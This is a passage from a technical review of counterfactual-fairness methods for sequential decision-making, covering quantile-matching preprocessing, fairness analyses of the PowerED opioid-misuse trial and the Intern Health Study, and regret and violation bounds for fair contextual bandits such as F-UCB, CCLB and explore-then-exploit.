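Members of group 1 have higher states but benefit less from the action at any given state. These two effects partly offset each other, and a rule that uses G can account for both. The unaware rule uses one threshold for everyone, so it acts much more often in group 1. At this stage, requiring fairness barely reduces the reward, and the fair rule achieves a higher reward than the unaware one because its preprocessing uses G.

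The fair policy loses reward later, as the groups drift apart. If everyone always received the action, the average state would settle at −1.4 in group 0 and 2.5 in group 1. For people at these averages, acting lowers the immediate reward by 0.48 in group 0 and raises it by 1.25 in group 1. By then the group can largely be inferred from X alone, so the unaware policy can act in one group and not in the other. The fair policy receives the same state, (−1.4, 2.5), for both people, so it has to treat them the same. Since acting gains 0.385 on average, it acts on both, which leaves the person in group 0 worse off. A similar drift would explain why the unaware policy in the *PyCFRL* example earned almost as much as the full one, while the fair policy earned clearly less.

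## Quantile matching and the opioid-misuse trial data

The additive method assumes that a patient who scores one point above the average of one group would also score one point above the average of the other. Zhang and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the reward and each component of the state have their own single noise variable and strictly increase with it, whatever the group, previous state and action. A patient would then have the same rank in either group, and the algorithm can estimate that rank from the data.

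### Matching ranks instead of distances

Suppose first-week pain scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 in group 0, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in group 1. A patient in group 1 who reports 5 is one standard deviation above the group's mean, higher than about 84% of the group. Quantile matching gives this patient the score with the same rank in group 0, which is 6 + 2 = 8. The additive method instead keeps the patient's one-point distance from the mean, which gives 6 + 1 = 7.

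The proof is short. Let x_g = f(g, u) be the score that a patient with noise u would have in group g. Then

P(X ≤ x_g | G = g) = P(f(g, U) ≤ f(g, u)) = P(U ≤ u)

and the last expression does not contain g. The first step needs noise that is independent of the group, and the second needs f to increase strictly with the noise.

In later weeks, the algorithm finds the patient's rank among people with the same group, previous state and action. It then looks up the score with that rank in the other group, starting from the counterfactual previous state. Suppose a patient in group 1 receives a call, and the expected next score is again 0.5x + 3 − a in group 0 and 0.5x + 2 − a in group 1, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The patient reports 4, half a standard deviation above the expected 3.5. In group 0, the expected score after a call is 6 if the counterfactual previous score is 8, so the new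 counterfactual score is 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 7.

| | Recorded in group 1 | Group 0, additive method | Group 0, quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Second week | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The two methods agree if the noise is additive. Quantile matching also handles groups whose scores vary by different amounts, and scores on a nonlinear scale, such as the cube root of an additive sum.

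To estimate the ranks, Zhang and colleagues usually fit 99 quantile regressions, one for each percentile from 1 to 99, and give each recorded value the rank whose predicted score is closest. This distorts extreme values. A reported value of 1 from a group 1 patient is three standard deviations below the mean and should map to 0, but the lowest available rank maps it to 1.35. Using fewer percentiles makes the matching worse. In a simulation with 500 people, the discordance (the share of decisions that would change with the group) was 0.085 with 9 percentiles, 0.044 with 99 and 0.043 with 499.

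The new assumption is weaker, but an analyst still cannot confirm it from recorded scores. Let U be standard normal, and suppose the score is 4 + U in group 1 and 6 − 2U in group 0. Both groups have the same distributions as before, but the patient in group 1 who reports 5 would now have reported 4 in group 0, not 8. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is less plausible when the noise represents something that affects the groups in opposite directions. They suggest that an analyst could test it after estimating the noise, but that may require further modelling assumptions.

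The score also cannot strictly increase with the noise when many noise values lead to the same one. The assumption therefore fails for the yes-or-no file in the hotline example, and whole-number pain scores can at best satisfy it approximately.

Zhang and colleagues suggest, as a plausible case, that the state is the pain a patient reports and the noise is the pain the patient feels. But the noise is independent of the group, so this implies that both groups feel equal amounts of pain. If Hispanic patients feel more pain than others, as the research on under-reporting suggests, matching ranks corrects only part of the error. A Hispanic patient at the 84th percentile of their group gets the same score as a patient at the 84th percentile of the other group, although the Hispanic patient may be in more pain.

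### What the new bounds add

The earlier theorems assumed that one constant, ε, limits the error in every counterfactual state and reward. Zhang and colleagues let the error vary from week to week. Their bound on lost reward keeps the earlier bound's three terms, but the first now covers only errors in the training data. It adds two terms for errors in the counterfactual states while the policy is in use. One covers the weeks up to any cut-off the analyst chooses, and the other covers later weeks, which count for less because of discounting.

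With γ = 0.9, everything after the first 50 weeks carries only 0.5% of the total weight, so even large errors in the distant future loosen this bound only slightly. The unfairness bound applies to one week at a time and depends on the largest error up to that week, without discounting, so it weakens over time if errors accumulate. It also adds √2 times the probability that the estimates fail badly, because every decision might then differ between the groups.

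In exchange, the proofs require bounded states, quantile functions that change smoothly, and separate data for the preprocessing and the policy. Like the earlier bounds, the new ones are informative only if the estimation error in the training data stays below λ₀/(4dL). Here d is the number of features, λ₀ measures how well the data cover them, and L limits how fast they change with the state. For a state scaled to run from 0 to 1, with ten features and L = 1, we calculate a limit of 0.025 even if λ₀ is 1, its largest possible value. If λ₀ is 0.01, the limit is 0.00025. A trial with a few hundred patients is unlikely to reach such precision.

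### Simulations with non-additive noise

In the main simulation, each of the state's two components is the cube root of a sum that includes the noise, so the additive assumption fails and the new one holds. The training data covered 100 to 2,000 people over 20 steps, with actions chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues repeated each setting 50 times and evaluated the policies on 10,000 new simulated people.

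The comparison included random, full and unaware policies, the additive method, and two corrections designed for single decisions, FLAP and ECOCF. FLAP replaces each state with an average of its counterfactual versions. ECOCF learns a Q-function that uses G, then averages its values over the groups. Both match ranks separately within each week and ignore how the patient reached that week's state.

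Quantile matching was fairer than every other policy except the random one, and its discordance fell as the sample grew. It obtained less reward than the full and unaware policies. The additive method was less fair than quantile matching and obtained less reward, and its results varied widely between repetitions. In a second environment with additive noise, the two preprocessing methods performed about equally well.

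The fairness of quantile matching depends on the quality of the quantile model. With 1,000 people, linear quantile regression gave a discordance of 0.038 in the cube-root environment and 0.011 in the additive one, while neural networks gave about 0.06 and 0.04. But in the additive environment, the linear regression used exactly the terms of the equation that generated the data, which an analyst with real records would not know. With a 20-dimensional state and up to 5,000 people, quantile matching needed larger samples to become reasonably fair, and it did no better than the additive method even though the noise was not additive.

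Discordance fell slightly as the number of steps rose from 10 to 100, probably because the quantile models had more transitions to learn from. This is some reassurance that accumulating errors do not make the policies less fair over longer records, at least in these two environments.

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately violated the monotonicity assumption in two environments, using a parameter u to set the size of the violation. In one, the noise enters the state as (1 − 0.5u|x|)U, where x is the previous state. Since x differs between a person's two counterfactual versions, the same noise can raise the state in one and lower it in the other. Discordance rose mildly with u. In the other environment, the state is a cube root minus u times the noise, and discordance stayed below about 0.1. This second result is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because when u is large, the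 state falls almost everywhere as the noise rises. This reverses the ranks in both groups alike, so quantile matching still finds nearly the right score.

### The PowerED trial

Both preprocessing methods were developed with the PowerED trial in mind. PowerED was a program for patients with pain who had been to an emergency department and were at risk of harm from opioids. Every week for 12 weeks, a reinforcement-learning algorithm chose one of three contacts for each patient: a recorded call of less than 5 minutes, a recorded call of 5 to 10 minutes, or a 20-minute call from a counsellor. The program aimed to reduce opioid misuse while saving counsellors' time. Piette and colleagues (2023), who report on the program in *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk*, expected the algorithm's decisions to improve as it learned which contact worked best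 for which patients.

The trial's registration, as copied in Veeva's *Reducing Non Medical Opioid Use*, lists a planned enrollment of 600 participants, with 300 in the program and 300 in "EUC", which usually stands for enhanced usual care. Wang and colleagues instead describe a comparison group that received weekly calls from a trained counsellor. The discrepancy does not affect the fairness analyses, which use only patients assigned to the algorithm.

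Access to counsellors could become unequal in two ways. An algorithm that uses ethnicity or sex can offer different calls to patients who report the same pain. The trial avoided this by leaving such attributes out, but under-reported pain could still distort its algorithm's decisions. The reward also depends on self-reporting, because it is 7 minus a risk score based on how patients say they use opioids. A group that under-reports misuse will seem to be doing well whatever contact it receives.

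### Two analyses of the same patients

Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both analysed 207 patients over 12 weeks. The state consisted of a pain score and a score for how much pain interferes with daily life. They considered education, ethnicity, sex and age one at a time, each reduced to two groups, and tested the policies on a random fifth of the patients, which is about 41 people. The first analysis averaged over 10 runs and the second over 50. Discordance was as follows:

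| Analysis | Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Uses the attribute | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 2025 | Omits the attribute | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2025 | Additive method | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 2026 | Uses the attribute | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 2026 | Omits the attribute | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 2026 | FLAP | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
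| 2026 | ECOCF | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 2026 | Additive method | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 2026 | Quantile matching | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In the 2026 analysis, quantile matching has the lowest discordance for education and ethnicity and ties with the additive method for age. For sex, omitting the attribute gives lower discordance than quantile matching (0.06 against 0.09). Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little connection with the pain scores, so omitting it removes most of the unfairness and the correction mainly adds estimation error.

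Omitting the attribute removes more than 60% of the discordance in every case except ethnicity in 2025, where it removes about 46%. This differs from the simulations, where the unaware policy could be as unfair as the full one. The difference suggests the pain scores contain fairly little information about group membership among these patients.

The estimated values of the policies are much harder to tell apart:

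| Analysis | Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Random | 56.61 | 56.54 | 56.53 | 56.66 |
| 2025 | Uses the attribute | 57.09 | 56.87 | 57.20 | 57.29 |
| 2025 | Omits the attribute | 57.01 | 57.00 | 56.96 | 57.21 |
| 2025 | Additive method | 57.05 | 56.93 | 56.95 | 57.11 |
| 2026 | Random | 57.04 | 56.92 | 57.02 | 57.04 |
| 2026 | Uses the attribute | 57.25 | 57.26 | 57.49 | 57.35 |
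| 2026 | Omits the attribute | 57.38 | 57.36 | 57.49 | 57.47 |
| 2026 | Additive method | 57.28 | 57.19 | 57.37 | 57.36 |
| 2026 | Quantile matching | 57.27 | 57.26 | 57.28 | 57.41 |

In 2026, the standard deviations between runs were 0.46 to 0.77, so no policy was more than one standard deviation better than choosing calls at random. In 2025, the runs varied less, and some policies were about two standard deviations better than random choice. These standard deviations also understate the uncertainty, because every run reuses the same 207 patients.

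The differences are also small in practical terms. With γ = 0.9, the weights of all future weeks add up to 10, so a value of 57 means an average reward of 5.7 a week. The largest gap between a learned policy and the random one is 0.67, or less than 0.07 points a week on the risk score. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method greatly improved fair access to counsellors without significantly reducing the benefit to the population. The data are consistent with this, but choosing calls at random is perfectly fair by this definition and lost almost as little benefit.

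When the actions have nearly the same value, small errors in the Q-function determine which one the policy picks. That may be why up to two thirds of the decisions change with the attribute in policies that use it, and why, in 2026, those policies gain nothing over policies that omit it. The margin condition in the unfairness theorems excludes this situation.

Two choices in the set-up limit what we can learn from the results about counselling. The reward includes no penalty for using a counsellor's time, so neither analysis models the scarcity that makes access a question of fairness. Zhang and colleagues leave limited resources to future work. Discordance also counts every change of action equally, including a switch from a short recording to a longer one. Wang and colleagues do report that the policy using the attribute tended to favour younger, more educated, non-Hispanic and male patients,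 and that their method reduced this bias.

The previous week's opioid use is also a likely confounder. According to Wang and colleagues, the trial's algorithm chose calls using both pain and the previous week's opioid use, which probably also predicts this week's risk score. But the state in both analyses contains only the two pain scores. Both analyses assume that last week's opioid use has no influence on this week's score once pain is known, which is hard to believe about opioid misuse. If the algorithm assigned counsellor calls to the patients at highest risk, those calls will look less effective than they were.

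### How the fairness scores depend on the model

Nobody knows which calls these patients would have received as members of another group, so both analyses calculate discordance from estimated counterfactuals, each under the assumptions of its own proposed method. Wang and colleagues generate the counterfactual scores from a model with additive, normally distributed noise. Zhang and colleagues use quantile matching, with a model fitted to all 207 patients, including those in the test set.

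If the evaluation and the policy's preprocessing used the same quantile model, the evaluation would convert a patient's recorded scores into counterfactual ones, and the preprocessing would convert them back. Apart from rounding, the policy would receive the same augmented state both times and choose the same call. Discordance would be close to zero even if the ranks were actually reversed between the groups. In the 2026 analysis, the two models have the same form but different training data. The scores of 0.09 to 0.11 for quantile matching therefore mostly measure how much two fits of one model differ, and are little evidence of whether its counterfactuals are right.

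Under additive scoring, the additive method had the lowest discordance of any policy except the random one, for every attribute. Under quantile scoring, its discordance for education rose from 0.06 to 0.14, and its discordance for ethnicity and sex was higher than when the sensitive attributes were simply omitted. The change in scoring is only one possible reason, since the runs and the neural networks also differed and omission also scored worse for education. Because each method did best on its own measure, the comparison cannot show which one treats patients more fairly.

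### Tests with known counterfactuals

Semi-synthetic tests avoid this problem by replacing the patients with a model fitted to their records. The model generates new patients, and the analyst can calculate what each of them would have reported in the other group.

Wang and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 patients over 12 weeks. To strengthen the influence of education, sex or ethnicity, they added a constant to the states of one group. The unaware policy became less fair as the constant grew, while the additive method remained fairer than both the unaware and the full policy. A policy that used the true counterfactual states was perfectly fair, so the remaining unfairness came from estimation error. This test favours the additive method because both the noise and the added constant have exactly the form it assumes.

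Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 training patients, and two of their earlier results reversed. For sex, quantile matching now had the lowest discordance of the learned policies, at 0.099 against 0.118 for omission. For ethnicity, its discordance was 0.091, higher than omission at 0.083, ECOCF at 0.064 and FLAP at 0.053. It beat the additive method on all four attributes. The ranking of methods for a given attribute appears too unstable to guide a choice between them.

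The differences in value became clear when the policies were evaluated on 10,000 simulated patients. By our calculation, quantile matching kept between 70% (ethnicity) and 93% (sex) of the full policy's gain over random choice. That gain was only 0.04 to 0.08 points a week.

The second dataset comes from the Intern Health Study, which followed 1,565 US medical interns for 26 weeks. Each week, an intern either received a phone notification or did not. The state contained steps, sleep and mood, the reward was the next week's mood, and the sensitive attribute was sex. Zhang and colleagues used 40% of the data to learn the policies, another 40% to fit the model used to measure fairness, and the rest for testing. This split avoids the overlap in the PowerED analysis, but the fairness measure still relies on quantile matching. The semi-synthetic version again has known counterfactuals.

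| Policy | Discordance, interns' data | Discordance, semi-synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Uses sex | 0.14 | 0.310 |
| Omits sex | 0.07 | 0.096 |
| FLAP | 0.06 | 0.017 |
| ECOCF | 0.06 | 0.019 |
| Additive method | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Quantile matching | 0.06 | 0.039 |

On the real data, all the policies that do not use sex directly are about equally fair, and their values again differ from that of random choice by less than one standard deviation. In the semi-synthetic test, quantile matching is less fair than the three other corrections. Zhang and colleagues think the environment contains too little unfairness to outweigh the errors from estimating so many quantiles, and they say their method may not be the best choice in such cases. An analyst with a small dataset would do well to try the simpler corrections first.

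### Software

The PyCFRL library lets analysts apply the additive method, from preprocessing to policy learning, without programming it. It can also estimate a policy's value and discordance and preprocess new observations once the policy is in use. Its discordance scores for real data depend on the fitted model, as the PowerED scores do. Zhang and colleagues separately provide the Python code for their quantile matching experiments. A user who runs both could score each policy under both sets of assumptions and check whether the ranking changes.

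## Counterfactual fairness while learning online in bandits

The PowerED policies were learned from past calls, whereas an online learner makes decisions about people while it is still finding out which actions work and which are fair. The simplest model of this is the contextual bandit. In each of T rounds, a person arrives with a context X, which includes G. The learner chooses an action A and sees its reward R, but not the rewards the other actions would have produced. Unlike in a Markov decision process, the action does not affect who arrives next. The learner has to divide its rounds between exploration (trying actions to learn about them) and exploitation (choosing what looks best so far).

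Write r(x, a) for the expected reward of action a in context x, and r_G(x, a) for what the expected reward would be if G were different. The action is fair for this person if

|r(x, a) − r_G(x, a)| ≤ τ

We call the difference between the two rewards the effect. Suppose an employer assigns recruits to teams and earns a reward of 1 whenever a recruit succeeds. With τ = 0.05, the employer may assign a woman to a team only if her chance of success there would change by at most five percentage points if she were a man. The constraint therefore concerns the result of a decision, whereas the preprocessing methods make only the decision fair. *Identifying Best Fair Intervention* (2021) used a similar gap between actual and counterfactual outcomes for the related task of finding the best intervention in a causal graph.

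Regret and violation measure a learner's performance. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best fair action. Violation is the sum, over all rounds, of the amount by which the size of the effect exceeds τ. The learner never observes r_G, so it gets no feedback on whether an action was fair.

### Allowing only actions that look safe

*Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (Huang, Zhang and Wu, 2021) was the first paper to put a counterfactual fairness constraint into a bandit. In its example, a website recommends items to customers and earns a reward when a customer clicks or buys. The method uses a known causal graph to find a small set W of variables that contains everything relevant to the reward. If three of ten binary variables are enough, the learner estimates 8 average rewards instead of 1,024.

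Their algorithm, F-UCB, does the following in each round:

1. Estimate the reward of each recommendation from past customers with the same values of W, once with the customer's real group and once with the other group.
2. Subtract the two estimates and add a margin for estimation error.
3. Discard every policy whose estimated effect plus margin exceeds τ.
4. Among the remaining policies, choose the one whose reward could plausibly be highest. This optimism makes the learner try actions it knows little about.

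The regret bound is of order √(|W|T)/(τ − Δ₀), where |W| is the number of combinations of values and Δ₀ is the largest effect under some policy that is always safe. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists and that all variables are discrete. When G affects the customer's other features, the data may not determine the counterfactual reward, so Huang and colleagues use upper and lower bounds on it. They define regret against the best policy, fair or not, but the regret bound makes sense only against the best fair policy, because a fair learner falls behind an unfair best policy by a fixed amount every round.

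In a simulated email campaign of 5,000 rounds with τ = 0.1, a standard bandit algorithm made 3,030 unfair recommendations and F-UCB made none. Raising τ to 0.5 reduced F-UCB's regret from 392 to 314.

The printed algorithm cannot have produced these results. With the experiment's settings, we calculate that the margin is at least 0.165 in round 5,000, even if all previous customers had the same values of W, and larger in every earlier round except the first. So no policy would have passed step 3 at τ = 0.1. The code must have used a smaller margin or fallen back on some other rule. In *Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness Constraints*, Chen, Tian and Quinn (2025) similarly say it is unclear how any policy could pass the test in the early rounds unless the learner knows a safe policy in advance.

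The algorithm also calculates the margin using only past customers from the person's own group. Suppose 1,000 women and two men with the same profile have received an item. For the next woman, the algorithm bases the margin on the 1,000 women, even though its estimate of what she would have gained as a man comes from two people, so it could declare the item fair with almost no evidence about men.

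### Putting a price on unfairness

Chen and colleagues do not require every action to be fair from the start. They allow violations and limit their total. Their reward is 0 or 1 and follows a logistic model:

r(x, a) = μ(θ·φ(x, a)), where μ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Here φ(x, a) is a known list of d numbers that describes the person and the action, and θ is an unknown list of weights. The counterfactual reward uses the same weights but replaces φ(x, a) with φ_G(x, a), in which G has its other value. Knowing θ would therefore be enough to determine which actions are fair.

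Their algorithm, CCLB, attaches a price λ to unfairness. In each round it does the following:

1. Estimate θ from the rewards so far and, among the plausible values, take the one that promises the highest reward.
2. Choose the action with the largest estimated value of r − λ(|effect| − τ).
3. Raise λ if the estimated effect of that action was larger than τ and lower it otherwise, keeping it between 0 and a maximum ρ.

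The main assumption is Slater's condition, which requires some policy, possibly a randomized one, to stay below the threshold τ by a margin δ. The maximum penalty weight ρ must be at least 2/δ. According to the theorem, regret grows like ρdS√T and total violation grows like √T, both up to logarithmic factors, where S bounds the size of θ. A stricter version of the algorithm aims below τ and is supposed to bring the total violation to zero.

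Huh, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness*, point out that the proof lets rounds below the threshold offset rounds above it in the total violation. With τ = 0.1, an effect of 0.2 for half of the applicants and 0 for the other half would count as no violation, even though the effect exceeds the threshold for the first half. They count each excess separately, as we did in the definition above.

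Chen and colleagues tested CCLB on simulated data with 20 actions, τ = 0.2 and up to 10,000 rounds. Penalised regret, which counts the reward of an unfair action as zero, grew almost in proportion to T for two algorithms without a constraint and much more slowly for CCLB. The stricter version of CCLB was meant to reduce violations but had slightly more than the ordinary version, although its penalised regret almost stopped growing after 6,000 rounds.

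The more serious problem is that the proof treats errors in predicting counterfactual rewards like errors in predicting real ones, because the real and counterfactual descriptions belong to the same space. Errors for real rewards shrink because the learner observes the reward after each prediction and corrects its estimate. The learner never observes counterfactual rewards, so its errors in predicting them need not shrink.

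### Two worlds with the same data

Huh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can get around this problem without a further assumption. Their example has two actions and a threshold of τ = 1/8. Everyone who arrives has the same context and therefore belongs to the same group, as in a clinic that treats only women. The expected rewards could be those of either of two worlds:

| | Action 1 | Action 1, with G changed | Action 2, with either value of G |
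|---|---|---|---|
| World 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| World 1 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

In world 0 both actions are fair and action 1 is better. In world 1 action 1 has an effect of 5/8, so only action 2 is fair. The clinic cannot tell which world it is in, because the worlds differ only in how action 1 would work for men.

Suppose a learner chooses action 1 in m of the T rounds on average. Since the data look the same in both worlds, m is the same too. In world 0, the learner loses 1/4 each time it chooses action 2, so its regret is (T − m)/4. In world 1, each choice of action 1 exceeds the threshold by 1/2 but earns 1/4 more than the fair action, so regret plus violation is m/4. These two totals sum to T/4, so the larger is at least T/8, or 125,000 in a million rounds. Its average per round is therefore at least 1/8, however long the learner continues.

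This example satisfies the assumptions of Chen and colleagues, including Slater's condition, because action 2 has no effect and so stays 1/8 below the threshold. By our calculation, either the regret in world 0 or the violation in world 1 is at least T/7, even under the more lenient measure, in which rounds can offset each other. Their 2025 theorem therefore cannot be correct as stated. Huang and colleagues' theorem fails on the same example, unless one also assumes that customers of both groups arrive with every profile.

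### The coverage condition

To rule out such cases, Huh and colleagues assume coverage. Imagine that the learner chose every action at random, and let

Σ = E[φ(X, A) φ(X, A)ᵀ]

be the resulting average. Coverage means that the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which they call σ₀², is greater than zero. The descriptions then vary in every direction, and a learner that explored long enough would learn all the weights in θ. In the clinic, real rewards depend on only one of two weights, and the counterfactual reward of action 1 also depends on the other. Σ has an eigenvalue of zero, so the condition fails. Policies learned from stored data need a similar assumption, but an online learner can create some of the missing data itself by choosing different actions. It cannot choose who arrives.

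*A Causal Decomposition Approach for Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Tian and Quinn, 2026) had already addressed the problem with a stronger assumption and some forced exploration. According to Huh and colleagues, the assumption requires each action to reveal all the weights by itself. Under the weaker condition, one action may reveal only the first weight and another only the second.

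The 2026 method also separates the effect of G into direct, indirect and spurious parts (the spurious part comes from confounders) and constrains each. An employer could therefore forbid a direct effect but tolerate some of the indirect one. Chen and colleagues (2026) show that regret and violation both grow more slowly than T, without requiring Slater's condition. Their estimator takes the same computing time in every round, whereas CCLB slows down as data accumulate. Another abstract for this work, *Towards Fair Sequential Decision-Making*, describes the regret for logistic rewards as nearly optimal, with a leading term similar to that of the unconstrained problem.

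Slater's condition gives the learner room below the threshold, while coverage gives it information about where the threshold lies. Researchers have been trying to do without Slater's condition in other bandits too. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which regret and violation grow like T^(3/4) without the condition, and aims to reduce this to √T. Such an improvement would not help in the clinic, because it would not provide the information that coverage does.

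### Why the best possible loss grows like T^(2/3)

Coverage makes learning possible, but the learner may have to pay for the information. Huh and colleagues prove this with another pair of worlds, which differ in one weight. It is 0 in world 0 and a small number α in world 1. There are three actions, and for one choice of their constants we calculate roughly these values:

| Action | Expected reward | Effect in world 0 | Effect in world 1 | Do its rewards reveal the weight? |
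|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-reward | 0.5 | 0 | α/4 | No |
| Safe | 0.5 − 0.03α | 0 | 0 | No |
| Informative | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The threshold τ is about α/8, so the high-reward action is fair in world 0 and unfair in world 1. To identify which world it is in, a learner has to take the informative action, which loses at least 0.17 in reward each time in either world.

Detecting a difference of size α takes about C/α² observations, where C is larger if each observation reveals less. The learner has two options:

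- It can use the informative action until it knows the answer, at a total cost of about C/α².
- It can do without the answer and guess. A wrong guess costs an amount proportional to α in each round, or about αT in total.

The proof quantifies the second option. If the learner uses the informative action fewer than C/α² times on average, its data in the two worlds are too similar to guide its choices. In every round, its probability of avoiding the high-reward action in world 0 plus its probability of choosing that action in world 1 is then at least 0.44, so it must make frequent mistakes in at least one world.

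A sensible learner takes the cheaper option, so the hardest problem is the one in which both cost the same. Setting C/α² = αT gives α = (C/T)^(1/3), and the loss is then

αT = C^(1/3) T^(2/3)

With C = 1 and a million rounds, leaving out constant factors, the costs are:

| α | Cost of finding out, C/α² | Cost of guessing, αT | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
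| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In an ordinary bandit, the worst-case loss grows only like √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds instead of 10,000, because the learner gets its information from the actions it is comparing. If two actions differ in value by α, each trial of the worse one loses only α. Telling them apart takes C/α² trials, for a total loss of C/α. Setting this equal to αT, the loss from taking the worse action in every round, gives α = √(C/T) and a loss of √(CT). Under the fairness constraint, the learner has to get its information by taking an action already known to be poor.

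These figures show how fast the loss grows, not how large it is. With the proof's constants and the values in our table of actions, the proven minimum loss at a million rounds is only about 230. The bound also describes the worst problem for each T, and the threshold in the proof's construction shrinks as T grows, to about 0.005 at a million rounds. A learner needs far less exploration when all effects are clearly above or below τ.

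A second theorem covers problems with more actions. Many actions have the same high reward, but only one of them is fair, and the learner has to find out which. With K actions and d weights, this multiplies the loss by the cube root of log K or d, whichever is smaller. Such problems resemble partial monitoring, where the learner does not see its own loss and T^(2/3) was already a familiar rate.

The bound does not apply under the stronger assumption of Chen and colleagues (2026), because two of the three actions give no information about the weight. A learner that gets useful information from every action may still achieve a rate close to √T.

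Fairness constraints that don't use counterfactuals can also increase regret. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how abruptly decisions may change between similar people. Its upper bound on regret is the usual √T plus a term for learning a decision boundary. When contexts have d ≥ 4 dimensions, that term grows like T^((d−2)/(d−1)), which is again T^(2/3) for d = 4 and grows faster for larger d. Under the constraint of Huh and colleagues, the exponent stays at 2/3 regardless of the number of weights.

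### Exploring first, then exploiting

A simple algorithm achieves the rate T^(2/3). Huh and colleagues call it explore-then-exploit:

1. For the first m rounds, choose actions at random.
2. Fit a logistic regression to the results and calculate a confidence interval for every reward and every effect.
3. In each later round, discard an action only if its whole interval for the effect lies outside the range from −τ to τ.
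4. Among the remaining actions, choose the one with the highest upper limit for the reward.

If the intervals are correct, the best fair action is never discarded. In each later round, the regret is at most the width of the chosen action's reward interval. The violation is at most the width of its effect interval, because that interval contains both the true effect and some acceptable value. Both widths shrink like √(V*/m), where V* is the largest variance with which a single random trial estimates a reward or an effect. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret and the violation are then each at most

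m + T√(V*/m)

With V* = 1 and a million rounds, 10,000 rounds of exploration reduce the error to 0.01 per round. The remaining rounds then add about 10,000 more to the regret. In general, the best number of exploration rounds, m, is of the order (V*)^(1/3) T^(2/3). In the hard examples, V* is within a constant factor of C, so the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors.

Explore-then-exploit keeps an action unless the data show it to be unfair, whereas F-UCB discards every action it cannot show to be fair. When the confidence intervals are wide, F-UCB can have no actions left, and explore-then-exploit will choose actions that turn out to be unfair. Explore-then-exploit also assigns actions at random to the first m people, which might be acceptable for film recommendations but hardly for hiring.

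Choosing the best m requires knowing V*, which depends on the unknown weights. The adaptive version decides how much to explore as it runs. It starts with n₀ random rounds. For each person who arrives after that, it compares the widest interval with n/T, where n is the number of exploration rounds used for the estimates. It exploits if the interval is narrower, and otherwise explores until n has doubled and fits the regression again. With n = 10,000 and a million rounds, for example, it exploits whenever the widest interval is below 0.01. Even a million such rounds would add at most 10,000 to the regret, which is no more than the exploration has already added.

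The algorithm excludes the person who triggered new exploration from the next regression, because people with wide intervals are unusual and including them for that reason would bias the sample. The adaptive version achieves the same rate without requiring V* as an input. It does require σ₀ and a limit on how flat the logistic curve can become. Flatness matters because rewards close to 0 or 1 provide little information about the weights.

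The guarantee is useful only in extremely long runs. It includes a factor of 1,024, and for three actions, two weights and V* = 2, we calculate that it is not useful before roughly half a billion rounds.

### The two experiments

Huh and colleagues tested both versions on simulated data against an unconstrained logistic bandit, CCLB, and the 2026 algorithm of Chen and colleagues. Each test had 10,000 rounds and ten repetitions. The version with a fixed exploration phase used the true weights and all future contexts to choose m, so it serves only as a benchmark.

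The first experiment used five actions, ten weights and a threshold of 0.05. One feature varied little in the real descriptions but a lot in the counterfactual ones. Its true weight was zero, so changing its scale did not affect the rewards or which actions were fair, only how hard these were to learn. As the scale was reduced from 1 to 1/8, V* rose from 2.58 to 21.52. In theory, the loss should then roughly double. Violation and penalised regret rose for the benchmark, and for the adaptive version they were higher at the largest V*.

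The second experiment adapted the simulation of Chen and colleagues (2025), with 20 actions and a threshold of 0.001. In both experiments, the two explore-then-exploit algorithms had less violation and penalised regret than the other learners. At every threshold tested, from 0.00025 to 0.01, one of these two algorithms had the lowest average penalised regret.

Some of the other algorithms had negative regret because regret compares their reward with that of the best fair action, and an unfair action can earn more. For example, action 1 in world 1 has a regret of −1/4 each time it is chosen. A low regret therefore means little unless the violation is also low.

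The results do not test the guarantee, because Huh and colleagues multiplied the width of their intervals by a constant of 0.01, making them at least a thousand times narrower than the proof requires. With intervals this narrow, the algorithms mostly act on their best estimates. The competing algorithms used constants of 2 and 0.25, and it is unclear how much of the difference in performance comes from this tuning. The second experiment also kept only contexts in which at least 12 of the 20 actions were fair. With a threshold of 0.001, this selects people for whom G makes almost no difference.

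### Who supplies the counterfactual description?

All the results on logistic rewards assume that the learner knows φ_G, the description of each person with G changed. The choice of φ_G also determines what counts as unfair. Chen and colleagues (2025) change G and keep the mediator M at its recorded value, so their formula measures only a direct effect. Huh and colleagues allow any φ_G, and in their second experiment they recalculate M as well.

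In that experiment, the true weight of G is zero, and G affects the reward only through M. If M were held at its recorded value, every action would therefore be fair and the constraint would not affect the decisions.

A person's recorded M does not fully determine the noise behind it, as with the files in the hotline example, so the simulation gives the learner the counterfactual value. An employer would have to estimate φ_G for each applicant, under assumptions like those of the additive and quantile methods. The bounds on regret and violation contain no term for errors in that estimate.

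## Fair actions versus fair outcomes

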